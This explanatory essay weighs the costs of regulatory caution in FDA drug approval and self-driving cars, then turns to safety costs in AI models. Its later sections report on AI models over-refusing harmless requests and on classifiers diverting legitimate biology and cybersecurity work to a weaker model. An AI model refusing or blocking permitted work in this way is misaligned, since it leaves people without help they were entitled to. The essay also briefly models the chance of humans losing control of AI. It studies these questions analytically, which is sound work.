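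Philipson estimates that speeding up development by one to six years would be worth $10 to $49 trillion. Hogberg (2026), in *The Trump Administration's Best Healthcare Idea Isn't the One Getting Attention*, gives a wider range from the same report, $4 to $61 trillion. The $61 trillion is six times $10.1 trillion, so it looks like six full years of benefits with no discounting. The $49 trillion is 4.8 years' worth, about what six years would come to if the later ones were discounted. The $4 trillion, if it is for a single year, implies a multiple of about six instead of 15. The total therefore ranges from trillions to tens of trillions of dollars, depending on the number of years and on one multiplier.

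That multiplier is high even compared with those in Philipson's earlier work. In the study of three success stories, a year's earlier entry gave patients roughly $4 of surplus for each extra dollar spent on HIV therapy, $6 for the breast cancer drug and less than $1 for the lymphoma drug. Those figures leave out quality of life, so they are probably too low. Still, using a multiple of four would reduce the $10 trillion to $2.7 trillion.

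A bigger problem with using total sales is that the $676 billion includes medicines people have taken for decades, and a faster FDA can't bring forward a pill that is already in the pharmacy. The gain would come only as new products replaced old ones. If that took 20 years and the market stayed the same size, the gain would be about $0.5 trillion a year, with a present value of $7.6 trillion at a 3% discount rate. Even this assumes that each new product is worth 15 times its price compared with the product it replaces, rather than with no treatment. Many new drugs improve only slightly on old ones, so their added value is far smaller.

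Saving the year also requires shortening some stage of drug development or review. Philipson told Fox News Digital that most of the decade a drug spends in development goes to testing whether it works, not whether it is safe, according to Fox Business' *The overlooked reason why new drugs take so long*. His proposals would shorten those tests, for example by comparing patients with outside data instead of a control group in the same trial. The user-fee laws mostly made the FDA review the same evidence faster, whereas shorter trials could leave it with less evidence. The $10 trillion calculation doesn't account for drugs that are approved but don't work.

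In a later newsletter, Unleash Prosperity said the report showed that faster approval could save Americans hundreds of millions of years of life. At the $100,000 per life-year implied by the 2008 study, $10 to $49 trillion would equal 100 to 490 million life-years.

### The beta-blocker deaths

Many of the death tolls cited in arguments about the FDA are calculated much more simply, by multiplying the lives a drug saves each year by the years of delay. The best-known example concerns beta blockers, drugs that slow the heart and make heart attack survivors less likely to die of another attack. Wardell, who had compared American and British medicines, estimated in the 1970s that the beta blocker practolol could save about 10,000 American lives a year. Writers usually credit the pharmacologist Louis Lasagna with a later, larger estimate that a seven-year delay led to as many as 119,000 deaths,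 which is exactly 17,000 a year times seven.

In the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which followed 3,837 heart attack survivors for about two years, 7.2% of those on the beta blocker propranolol died, against 9.8% of those on a placebo. At that rate, saving 17,000 lives a year means starting some 650,000 new survivors on the drug every year, unless the benefit keeps growing after the trial ends. A Norwegian trial of another beta blocker, timolol, found an effect about twice as large, which would lower the number to around 300,000. Doctors would also have had to prescribe the drug widely from the first year, although they tend to take up new treatments slowly.

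It also assumes that patients had no alternative. Propranolol had been on the American market since the late 1960s, and doctors could legally prescribe it for uses the FDA hadn't approved. Approval still mattered, because some patients couldn't take propranolol and many doctors won't prescribe a drug for an unapproved use without official backing. But the loss from the delay is limited to people who would have taken a beta blocker if one had been approved for this use and otherwise didn't, and they are fewer than the people who could have benefited.

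The timing is the weakest part of the 119,000 figure. Both trials reported in 1981, and the FDA approved timolol for heart attack survivors that November. Earlier trials had suggested the same benefit since the mid-1970s, and a bolder agency might reasonably have acted on them. But the figure counts all seven years as FDA delay, as if the 1981 results had been known at the start. Meanwhile, practolol, the drug in Wardell's estimate, had damaged some British patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens, and its maker had withdrawn it from general use.

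## How can harms avoided be weighed against benefits never seen?

Nobody can name any of the 119,000 people in the beta-blocker estimate. The drug would have saved some of the heart attack survivors who died in the 1970s but not others, and their death certificates don't show which. In *A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, the economist Alex Tabarrok writes that the people a drug would have saved lie in an "invisible graveyard". People harmed by a drug that the FDA approved are easier to identify, and newspapers write about them.

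The people a regulator protects are just as hard to find, because a woman who never took a dangerous pill doesn't know she would have taken it.

### Thalidomide in America

The drug company William S. Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States in September 1960 and hoped to start early the next year. Frances Kelsey kept sending the application back, first because the safety evidence was thin and then because British doctors had reported nerve damage. She didn't know that the drug caused birth defects. By the time doctors abroad made that connection, in November 1961, she had delayed its approval for more than a year. Merrell withdrew the application in March 1962.

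Thalidomide caused severe deformities in more than 10,000 children worldwide. The official American count was 17, which later research suggests was too low. Estimating how many American children the delay spared takes the same kind of arithmetic as for beta blockers. West Germany had about a million births a year, and roughly 5,000 children were affected there in about four years of sales. America had more than four times as many births a year. If Merrell had sold the drug from March 1961 until the German withdrawal that November, and Americans had used it as Germans did, about 4,000 American children would have been affected.

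That figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. German sales were highest in the last two years, which would push it up, but Germans could buy the drug without a prescription, which would push it down. The delay also did harm, because people who couldn't get thalidomide took barbiturates, which are much easier to overdose on. Thalidomide later proved useful too, and the FDA approved it for a complication of leprosy in 1998 and for a blood cancer in 2006, with strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women. Reviewers often improve a drug this way, by restricting who takes it or lowering the dose, instead of stopping it. The people they protect are then even harder to count.

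*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a page on FDAReview.org, points out that a false approval corrects itself because a drug in use produces evidence of its harm, while a blocked drug produces no evidence of the good it would have done. But the correction can be slow, as with thalidomide, which was on sale in Germany for four years before anyone stopped it. A false rejection can also come to light if another country approves the drug, which is how Wardell found the medicines that Americans were missing.

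### Are regulators too cautious?

If the public sees only one kind of victim, a regulator who wants to keep their job will worry most about that kind. The Cato Institute (2016), a libertarian think tank, calls false rejections "career-friendly" mistakes. Such mistakes attract little press, and drug companies rarely complain loudly because they don't want to antagonize the FDA or alarm their investors. In 1974 the head of the FDA, Alexander Schmidt, said he couldn't find any case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug.

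This argument works best when patients don't know what they are missing. In the late 1980s, people with AIDS knew which experimental drugs they wanted, and in 1988 more than a thousand people protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand them. Cato's own example of a false rejection is eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. The FDA approved it in September 2016, after a long campaign by patients' families. The main study had only 12 patients, and the head of the agency's drug centre overruled reviewers who thought the evidence was too weak.

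The review deadlines that came with user fees put pressure on the FDA too, since it needs Congress to renew the fees every five years. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that approvals bunched up in the weeks before the deadline. Drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times, and 4.4 times the odds of later getting a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Withdrawals are rare, so the first figure is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8).

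FDA analysts replied in the same journal that some of the data was wrong and that they couldn't reproduce the result from the agency's own records. Carpenter and his co-authors published a correction but stood by their conclusion. The 5.5 comes from data the team later revised, so the exact figure shouldn't carry much weight. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues reported the same pattern in a study that counted safety alerts as well as warnings and withdrawals.

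Even if the pattern is real, rushing may not be the cause. Drugs with ambiguous evidence take longer to review, so they are more likely to reach the deadline, and they may also be more likely to turn out badly. But the comparison group included drugs that the FDA approved after their deadlines, and many of those were presumably hard cases too.

This evidence contradicts the claim that regulators only feel pressure to say no, but it doesn't show that the FDA is too lax overall. The pressure to approve is strongest when patients are organized or when the agency has promised an answer by a certain date. A deadline can bring good drugs to patients sooner and also let more bad ones through. Philipson and colleagues estimated in their study of the user-fee laws that the gains were larger than the harms. The dispute has continued since the FDA began offering some companies reviews of one to two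 months in 2025, with critics questioning the downsides of faster reviews in Bloomberg Law's *Faster FDA Reviews Cut Red Tape, But Critics Wonder at What Cost* (2026).

### Adding up both mistakes

A regulator's motives can't settle whether its standards are too strict. For that, someone has to compare what the two mistakes cost.

Suppose companies submit 100 drugs for a deadly disease. Half of them work, and each of these would save 1,000 lives. The other half do nothing for the disease and have side effects that would kill 100 people each. The regulator can't tell which is which without a trial, and trials sometimes mislead. With a strict standard, the results are:

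| | 50 drugs that work | 50 drugs that do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40 drugs: 40,000 people saved | 1 drug: 100 people killed |
| Rejected | 10 drugs: 10,000 people not saved | 49 drugs: 4,900 people spared |

The mistakes lead to 10,100 deaths. With a looser standard, the regulator approves 48 of the drugs that work and 10 of the harmful ones. The working drugs it rejects would have saved 2,000 people, and the harmful drugs it approves kill 1,000. That makes 3,000 deaths from mistakes, so the looser standard is much better.

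Now suppose the disease is milder, and a drug that works saves only 50 lives. The strict standard leads to 500 deaths through false rejections and 100 through the false approval, or 600 in total. The looser one leads to 100 and 1,000, or 1,100 in total, so this time the strict standard is better.

A newspaper could find only the people who died from approved drugs. A regulator who cares only about those deaths will choose the strict standard for both diseases. That choice is right for the milder disease, but for the deadly one it leads to 7,100 more deaths than the looser standard.

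### The best standard for each disease

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, do this calculation for real diseases. In a typical drug trial, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. They use Bayesian decision analysis to work out what that chance should be. They assign a probability to each possible truth (the drug works or it doesn't) and a number to the harm from each mistake, then look for the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm.

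*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, an earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), sets out the method in detail. They measure the harm of rejecting a drug that works by the severity of the disease, on a scale from 0 to 1. To calculate severity, they add the deaths from the disease to the years that people live with it, weighted by how disabling it is, and divide by the number of people who have the disease or died of it. They measure the harm of approving a useless drug by applying the same formula to the adverse effects of medical treatment in general, which gives 0.07 for every disease.

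The best pass mark for a trial of a given size is then:

z = x/2 − ln(R)/x

Here z is the pass mark, which is how much better patients on the drug must do than the comparison group, measured in standard errors (the typical size of a chance difference). On the same scale, x is the expected result for a drug that works, and it grows with the size of the trial. R is the harm from a false rejection divided by the harm from a false approval, assuming the drug is as likely to work as not. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, ln(R) is zero and the pass mark is halfway between the expected results for a useless drug and a working one. If false rejections do more harm, the pass mark drops.

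For pancreatic cancer, R is 0.71 divided by 0.07, or about 10. With 1,027 patients in each arm of the trial, x is 2.83 and the pass mark is about 0.6. A useless drug would exceed that mark by chance about 28% of the time.

| | Pancreatic cancer | Prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false rejection | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Cost of a false approval | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Patients in each half of the trial | 1,027 | 2,414 |
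| Best chance of passing a useless drug | 27.9% | 1.2% |

*From Montazerhodjat and Lo. The 2019 version gives 23.9 to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5% for prostate cancer.*

The method also counts the harm from delay. A larger trial makes both mistakes less likely, but everyone waits longer for the result. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that each extra patient in each half of the trial adds harm equal to 0.004% of what society would lose by rejecting a drug that works. With 1,027 patients in each half, the harm from delay comes to about 4% of that loss. This harm is partly why the best trial for pancreatic cancer is less than half the size of the one for prostate cancer.

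Repeating the calculation for 25 leading causes of death shows that the usual 2.5% threshold is too strict for 20 of them and too loose for the other five, which are diabetes, chronic lung disease, chronic kidney disease, breast cancer and prostate cancer. Those five make up about three quarters of all the cases on the list, so critics who say the FDA is too cautious are right about most of the diseases but wrong about the ones most patients have.

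The 28% figure in effect assumes that a drug that works would cure everyone, because Montazerhodjat and Lo set the harm of rejecting such a drug equal to the full severity of the disease. Most new drugs for pancreatic cancer do far less. If a drug removed only a tenth of the disease's burden, rejecting it would do about as much harm as approving a drug that doesn't work, and the formula would give a threshold of about 8% for a trial of the same size.

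The result also depends on the estimated chance, before the trial, that the drug works. The 28% threshold is based on a 50% chance. If the chance is 60%, Montazerhodjat and Lo calculate that the best threshold rises to 51.2%, so more than half of useless drugs would pass. Much of the increase comes from choosing a smaller trial, since their formula gives a threshold of about a third when the trial size is unchanged.

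A looser standard would also encourage drug companies to test more doubtful drugs. At a threshold of 27.9%, a company with a doubtful drug would have more than a one in four chance of approval, instead of one in forty, so it would be more willing to pay for the trial. If the share of useless drugs among those tested rose from half to three quarters, their share among approved drugs would rise from about 22% to nearly half. The best threshold would then be lower than the one the regulator had announced.

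### The case for imperfect self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a good test of this reasoning because they are an AI product and people already keep records of crashes. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organization RAND estimated how many people would die if regulators waited for nearly perfect cars.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of the 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves modeled. In one, Americans can buy self-driving cars from 2020 that are 10% safer than the average human driver. The cars become about 90% safer by 2035, and after 40 years they account for 80% of all miles. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other scenario, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040. People trust these cars more and adopt them faster, reaching 80% of miles in 30 years, but by 2070 the cars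 have saved only 580,000 lives, about 520,000 fewer than in the first scenario. An early launch saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios.

Very few of those 520,000 people die for lack of a car that is 10% safer. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, so if such cars drove 1% of all miles, they would prevent about 37 deaths a year. Nearly all the loss comes later, as with a drug that doctors are slow to adopt. People start switching 20 years later, so many more of them are still driving themselves in the 2050s and 2060s.

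So the forecast depends on the length of the wait and on whether cars must be widely used to become safe. Kalra and Groves assume that cars improve faster the more they drive on public roads. If small test fleets could improve just as fast, the cars would be 90% safer by 2035 even without an early launch, and a rule demanding that level of safety would delay them by 15 years instead of 20.

The two researchers didn't present these scenarios as predictions. Users of their model choose how safe the cars are at first, how fast they improve and how quickly people adopt them (Kalra and Groves, 2017, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*). Kalra also warned that a backlash against one crash could halt the industry, and thought the best launch date was probably between the two extremes. RAND disclosed that her spouse ran a self-driving vehicle company and said this had not influenced the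 report.

### What driverless taxis have shown

In October 2020, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix, though carmakers didn't start selling driverless cars to the public that year.

The best independent evidence on Waymo's safety is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund. Companies have to report even tiny bumps involving driverless cars, while human drivers often don't report theirs, so a simple count would make the driverless cars look worse than they are. For the study, *Rise of the machines*, which covers four cities, researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million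 miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

Waymo's robotaxis had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but the advantage varied a lot between cities. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers, though over very few miles.

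Waymo reported its own, more recent figures in September 2026. Over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. The company calculates that this amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes, which implies about 185 actual crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. The people who would have been hurt in the other crashes will never know it, so they are as hard to identify as the people in the invisible graveyard, who are harmed by delay.

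The crashes that do happen are easy to see. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while its crash rate per mile fell. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* (GHSA), the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but quietly accept the deaths that human drivers cause.

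The comparison with human drivers has weaknesses. The human average includes people driving drunk or texting, so Waymo's advantage over a sober, attentive driver is probably smaller. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the IIHS data also includes no freeway driving by Waymo, though freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Waymo has since started driving on freeways, and it recalled almost 3,900 cars after some drove into construction zones there.

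Empty cars are a bigger problem. They lower Waymo's injury rate because they have no passengers to injure. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger. If a Waymo ride replaces a trip in someone's own car, it therefore takes almost two miles of driving to move a passenger one mile. Doubling Waymo's crash rates to allow for this would still leave it ahead, but would reduce its advantage from 68% to 36%, and from 81% to 62% in injury crashes. This adjustment is rough because it applies a 2026 figure to older data, and it would be too harsh if the ride replaced an ordinary taxi, which also drives around empty.

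Kalra and Groves were forecasting deaths, for which there is much less evidence. At the national rate, human drivers would kill only about three people in 270 million miles. In 2016 Kalra and a colleague calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo has nearly reached that distance, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes, so it would need to drive further.

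### How the RAND assumptions held up

Kalra and Groves' early scenario starts with cars that are 10% safer than human drivers. Waymo's cars were already far safer than that during the IIHS study, and close to 75% safer, which Kalra and Groves used as one definition of nearly perfect. Waymo reached that level with a small fleet in the early 2020s, long before the 2040 launch in the waiting scenario. A rule requiring 65% fewer crashes than human drivers might have delayed Waymo very little if it allowed testing on public roads, but it could still have held back a weaker competitor.

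There is also little sign so far that more driving makes the cars much safer. In Waymo's March 2026 update, which covered about 170 million miles, the cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. After another 100 million miles, the figure is still 82%. The cars may have improved while taking on harder roads, which would hide the progress. But the argument for launching early is weaker if cars can become safe while few are on the road and then improve slowly.

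The assumption that adoption takes decades looks right, or even optimistic. All of Waymo's driverless miles so far add up to less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in one year. Safety rules are only one possible reason, since sensors are expensive and the company has to map each city before it can start there. Blaming regulators for the whole gap between today's fleet and RAND's early scenario wrongly assumes that the scenario would have happened without the rules.

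Kalra's worry about a backlash came partly true when a crash ended one company's driverless taxi service, though it didn't stop the industry. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors company, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of misrepresenting how safe its cars were. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following year, while Waymo kept growing.

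A regulator can also let a company start with a small fleet, an option RAND's two scenarios don't include. Over 10 million miles, human drivers would have about 41 crashes serious enough to report. A fleet as good as Waymo's would have about 13, and one twice as dangerous as human drivers would have about 81. The difference would be obvious, and the trial would cause at most about 40 extra crashes, most of them minor. Montazerhodjat and Lo mention similar proposals to approve drugs in stages. Starting small works for cars because even a dangerous fleet can do only limited harm if it is small, which isn't true of a catastrophic risk. Regulators also need to know both crashes and miles, but American rules require companies to report only crashes. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but regulators can't do the same calculation for companies that don't.

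## What do safety measures built into an AI model cost?

A model can carry a safety tax even if it is released on time. Safety training may have made it worse at maths, it may refuse a nurse's harmless question about a toxin, or the chips used to test it could have served customers instead.

Performance lost to safety training is the simplest of these costs to define. Researchers give the model the same test before and after the training and subtract the second score from the first. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a training method meant to avoid the loss, measures it as the fall in reasoning performance, or as zero if performance does not fall.

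The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. To measure it, somebody has to decide which requests are harmless. Some companies send suspicious requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. The fallback rate is the share of all use, harmless or not, that they divert this way.

The resource cost is the share of computing power or staff time that goes to safety research and testing. It partly trades off against the other costs, since a company that spends more on its safeguards can make them block fewer harmless requests.

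### The alignment tax

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) ran some of the first experiments on whether making language models more helpful, honest and harmless makes them worse at other tasks, such as writing code. AI safety researchers already called this loss an "alignment tax". The simple methods tested did not make large models perform worse.

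Two papers in 2022 found that training a model on human ratings of its answers can make it worse in some ways and better in others. OpenAI trained GPT-3 this way to produce InstructGPT. The training lowered scores on some tests of reading comprehension and translation, but OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the original training text. People also preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Anthropic found that similar training made its small models worse on a range of tests, while its larger models did as well as before or better. It called the improvement an "alignment bonus".

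*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss of general performance that safety training "will inevitably" cause. The 2022 results contradict "inevitably", though they may not carry over to newer models. The original GPT-3 was bad at following instructions, so it had a lot to gain from training on human ratings. A model that already follows instructions has less to gain from learning what to refuse.

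### Safety training and reasoning

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured the loss in reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They trained s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. Each refusal came after long reasoning in one version of the training data, SafeChain, and after a short, fixed thought in the other, DirectRefusal.

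| | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

*Results for s1.1-32B, from Huang and colleagues. Accuracy is the average of three tests in maths and science.*

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it was before it learned to reason. It also used less computing power than SafeChain, taking ten minutes on eight chips compared with fifteen.

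The smaller loss, from SafeChain, is less certain than the averages suggest. One of the three tests, a maths competition called AIME, has only 30 problems, so the fall from 40% to 30% means the model solved nine instead of twelve. The results also varied between models. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, a DeepSeek model lost only one percentage point with SafeChain. A third model, LIMO32B, lost eight points and gave slightly more harmful answers than before. The SafeChain paper had reported improved reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues could not reproduce this.

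A frontier developer would probably lose less reasoning ability. The team trained the model on refusals alone after its reasoning training had finished, with no maths or science problems to help preserve that ability. DeepSeek says it trained R1 for harmlessness and reasoning together. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists other remedies, such as better examples of safe reasoning and freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. According to the 2025 survey, earlier remedies had reduced the loss but not removed it.

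Some of the measured gain in safety may also be over-refusal. One of the team's examples of a harmful question is what "the f word" is in Spanish, which a language student might well want to know. A model that refuses to answer scores as safer, and the study didn't separately test whether models refuse harmless questions.

### Harmless requests that the model doesn't answer

AI companies often test for over-refusal and publish the results in a system card, a safety report that accompanies a new model. They write harmless requests on sensitive subjects and count how many the model refuses. Anthropic's system cards from 2025 report a rate well below 1%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says the model "rarely over-refused" such requests.

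But these tests miss most of the safeguards that the public encounters. Fable and Mythos are the same model. Anthropic sells Fable to everyone with added classifiers, separate AI systems that look for risky requests. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. The finding about over-refusal comes from Mythos 5.1, so it measures how often the model itself refuses, not how often Fable's classifiers intervene.

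When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. They covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities, and passed those requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The 5% figure includes requests that Anthropic was right to block, so it is not an over-refusal rate. It also counts a session of fifty requests as affected even if only one triggers a classifier. The figure dates from the launch, before the model's withdrawal and return. Montti (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*, reports that the company added another classifier in July that might increase the number of harmless requests blocked.

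An average also doesn't show which users are most affected. A novelist might never trigger a classifier, while a biologist at launch would have had most of their work sent to the older model. In August, a new classifier reduced the number of biology requests sent to the older model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic says the new version still generally catches dangerous requests. If so, most of the biology requests diverted at launch were ones Anthropic would later let Fable answer.

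Anthropic defends the broad classifier as a way to avoid delay, because waiting for a more precise one would have held the model back from everyone by "weeks or months". Programmers got Fable 5 in June, but someone who wanted it to explain their lab results may have had to wait until August. Over-blocking would have delayed that use by about two months, even though the model came out on time. Researchers in virology or drug design were still waiting after the August update, unless they could get special access.

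Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards, so comparing them isolates the safeguards' effect. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software blog post, reports from Anthropic's figures that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, where models complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. The blogger says the cybersecurity safeguards caused the loss on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

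The loss was smaller on Agents' Last Exam, another test of practical tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and that the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The overall rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks, at least three times the share of sessions that Anthropic reported. If Fable would have done as well on the diverted tasks as on the rest, the safeguards lowered the overall score by only about 0.8 points.

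### How much computing power goes to safety?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how they divide their computing power. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research computing power between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers one week at one company and relies on staff labelling their own work as best they could.

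The share is still large in dollars. Gan (2026) reports in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. If about 60% of that went to research, as one estimate for 2025 suggests, 6% of the research spending is roughly $200 million a quarter. Staff time is harder to price. The system card for Fable 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours probing Fable 5's safeguards before launch, which would cost only about $200,000 at $200 an hour.

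In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligent AI. In 2024, a group of prominent researchers asked companies to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety and ethical use. Gan, an economist, instead calculates how much safety research a company could do if its customers gave up a fixed amount of service.

In Gan's model, a company starts with 50% of its computing power in research that makes models more capable, 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers. The model covers an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top human experts. Over that period, a regulator lets customers lose up to 11.5% of the value they would otherwise get from the service. Gan assumes that this value is proportional to the square root of computing power, so customers can keep 88.5% of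 the value with 0.885², or 78%, of the computing power that originally served them. Their share of the company's computing power falls from 45% to about 35%, and the difference goes to safety research, whose share rises to 14.8%.

That calculation doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is or how well safety research works. The 14.8% is the share that the regulator's chosen budget allows, and doubling the budget would raise it to about 23%. These are shares of all computing power, whereas Anthropic reported a share of research computing power. By Anthropic's measure, the 14.8% becomes 23% and Gan's starting point is 9%, so his imaginary company begins with more safety research than Anthropic reported.

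To estimate what the extra research achieves and when to do it, Gan assumes a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of AI during the 18 months. Spending a constant 14.8% of computing power on safety lowers that to 58%. Spending more than a third at first, then cutting back to 5% by the halfway point, lowers it to 51% at the same cost to customers. The early spending helps more because early discoveries reduce all the later risk, and customers lose less while the models are weaker. These results depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research progresses, which nobody has measured.

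The computing power could come from capability research instead of customers. Each percentage point taken from that research delays the end of the 18 months by about three days, which turns this part of the safety tax into a delay cost. In Gan's main case, taking the computing power from customers costs less if they can use most of the chips that become free when the research ends. Taking it from research costs less if capability research uses more than about 64% of computing power. In the first half of 2026, at least 73% of Anthropic's computing spending went to something other than paying customers, so Gan concludes that the computing power should come from research. But the 73% includes free users and the company's own use of its models, and he acknowledges that the true research share could be below 64%.

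### From a refusal rate to lost value

A lower benchmark score reduces welfare only if someone gets a worse result because of it. A translator loses nothing when her model solves nine competition problems instead of twelve, and even on tests that resemble real work, higher scores don't necessarily mean that people produce more. Scores can also exaggerate what users lose. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in independent tests affected by the safeguards, Fable 5's score on GPQA's hardest questions fell from 93% to 56%. In Anthropic's app, Opus 4.8 would have answered the blocked questions. Opus is a strong model, so a fall that large probably means that the testers counted those questions as wrong.

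The lost value from fallbacks is the number of sessions, times the share that fall back, times the share of those that are harmless, times the value lost in each one. Suppose people use a model for 100 million sessions a month, and each gives them a consumer surplus of $2. The safeguards divert 5% of sessions, half of which are harmless. The older model gives people $1.60 of value instead of $2, so each harmless fallback costs them $0.40:

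100 million × 5% × 50% × $0.40 = $1 million a month

The 5% is Anthropic's upper limit, and the other numbers are invented. Estimating the loss as 5% of the $200 million total, or $10 million, assumes that every diverted session was harmless and lost all its value.

The weakest assumption is that a diverted session has the same value as any other. Classifiers divert sessions on biology and cybersecurity, where a better model might help someone develop a drug or fix a dangerous flaw. If just 1% of the harmless fallbacks are professional research on which the newer model would have been worth $100 more, those 25,000 sessions add $2.5 million, and the total more than triples even though the fallback rate stays the same.

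The estimate also leaves out any harm the safeguards prevented in the other half of the diverted sessions, and preventing one serious attack could outweigh years of lost convenience.

### Do users pay more for a safer model?

Some safety work makes a product better for the person who buys it. A company whose AI reads incoming email has good reason to pay extra for a model that ignores malicious instructions hidden in a message. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model on one external test of resistance to such instructions. Another example is InstructGPT, which people preferred to the much larger GPT-3. The tax on buyers is negative when they value the safety more than the performance they give up.

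Safeguards against biological weapons mostly protect people other than the buyer and seller. Each buyer gets almost the same protection whichever model they choose, so they have little reason to pay more for one with safeguards. Biologists may even pay to avoid them. Those who go through Anthropic's vetting to get looser safeguards must think the difference is worth at least the trouble of applying.

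Current prices don't reveal how much a safeguard is worth. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both launched at $10 per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists lower prices of $8 and $40 for both new models. Because Anthropic vets Mythos users, nobody can see how many customers would pay extra for either version. A company could find out by offering the same safeguard to randomly chosen customers at different prices. That would work for protection against malicious emails, but the amount customers would pay for a safeguard against biological weapons would leave out its value to nearly everyone it protects.

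## How much later do AI models arrive under stricter rules, and for whom?

Wardell measured the drug lag by checking which medicines had reached British patients but not American ones. In June 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, published the closest equivalent for AI products, which reach Americans first.

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers recorded whether each model reached the EU and Britain later than the United States, or never reached them. They used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

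The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the 375 releases in the EU and 7% in Britain. Markeviciute, in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, gives the EU figure as "at least 11%", which makes sense because a count from public sources may miss short delays. GovAI tentatively names regulation as the main cause in 56 of 68 cases. In nine others, the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The 68 cases seem to count a model twice if it was late in both places, because 11% of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26, for a total of about 67.

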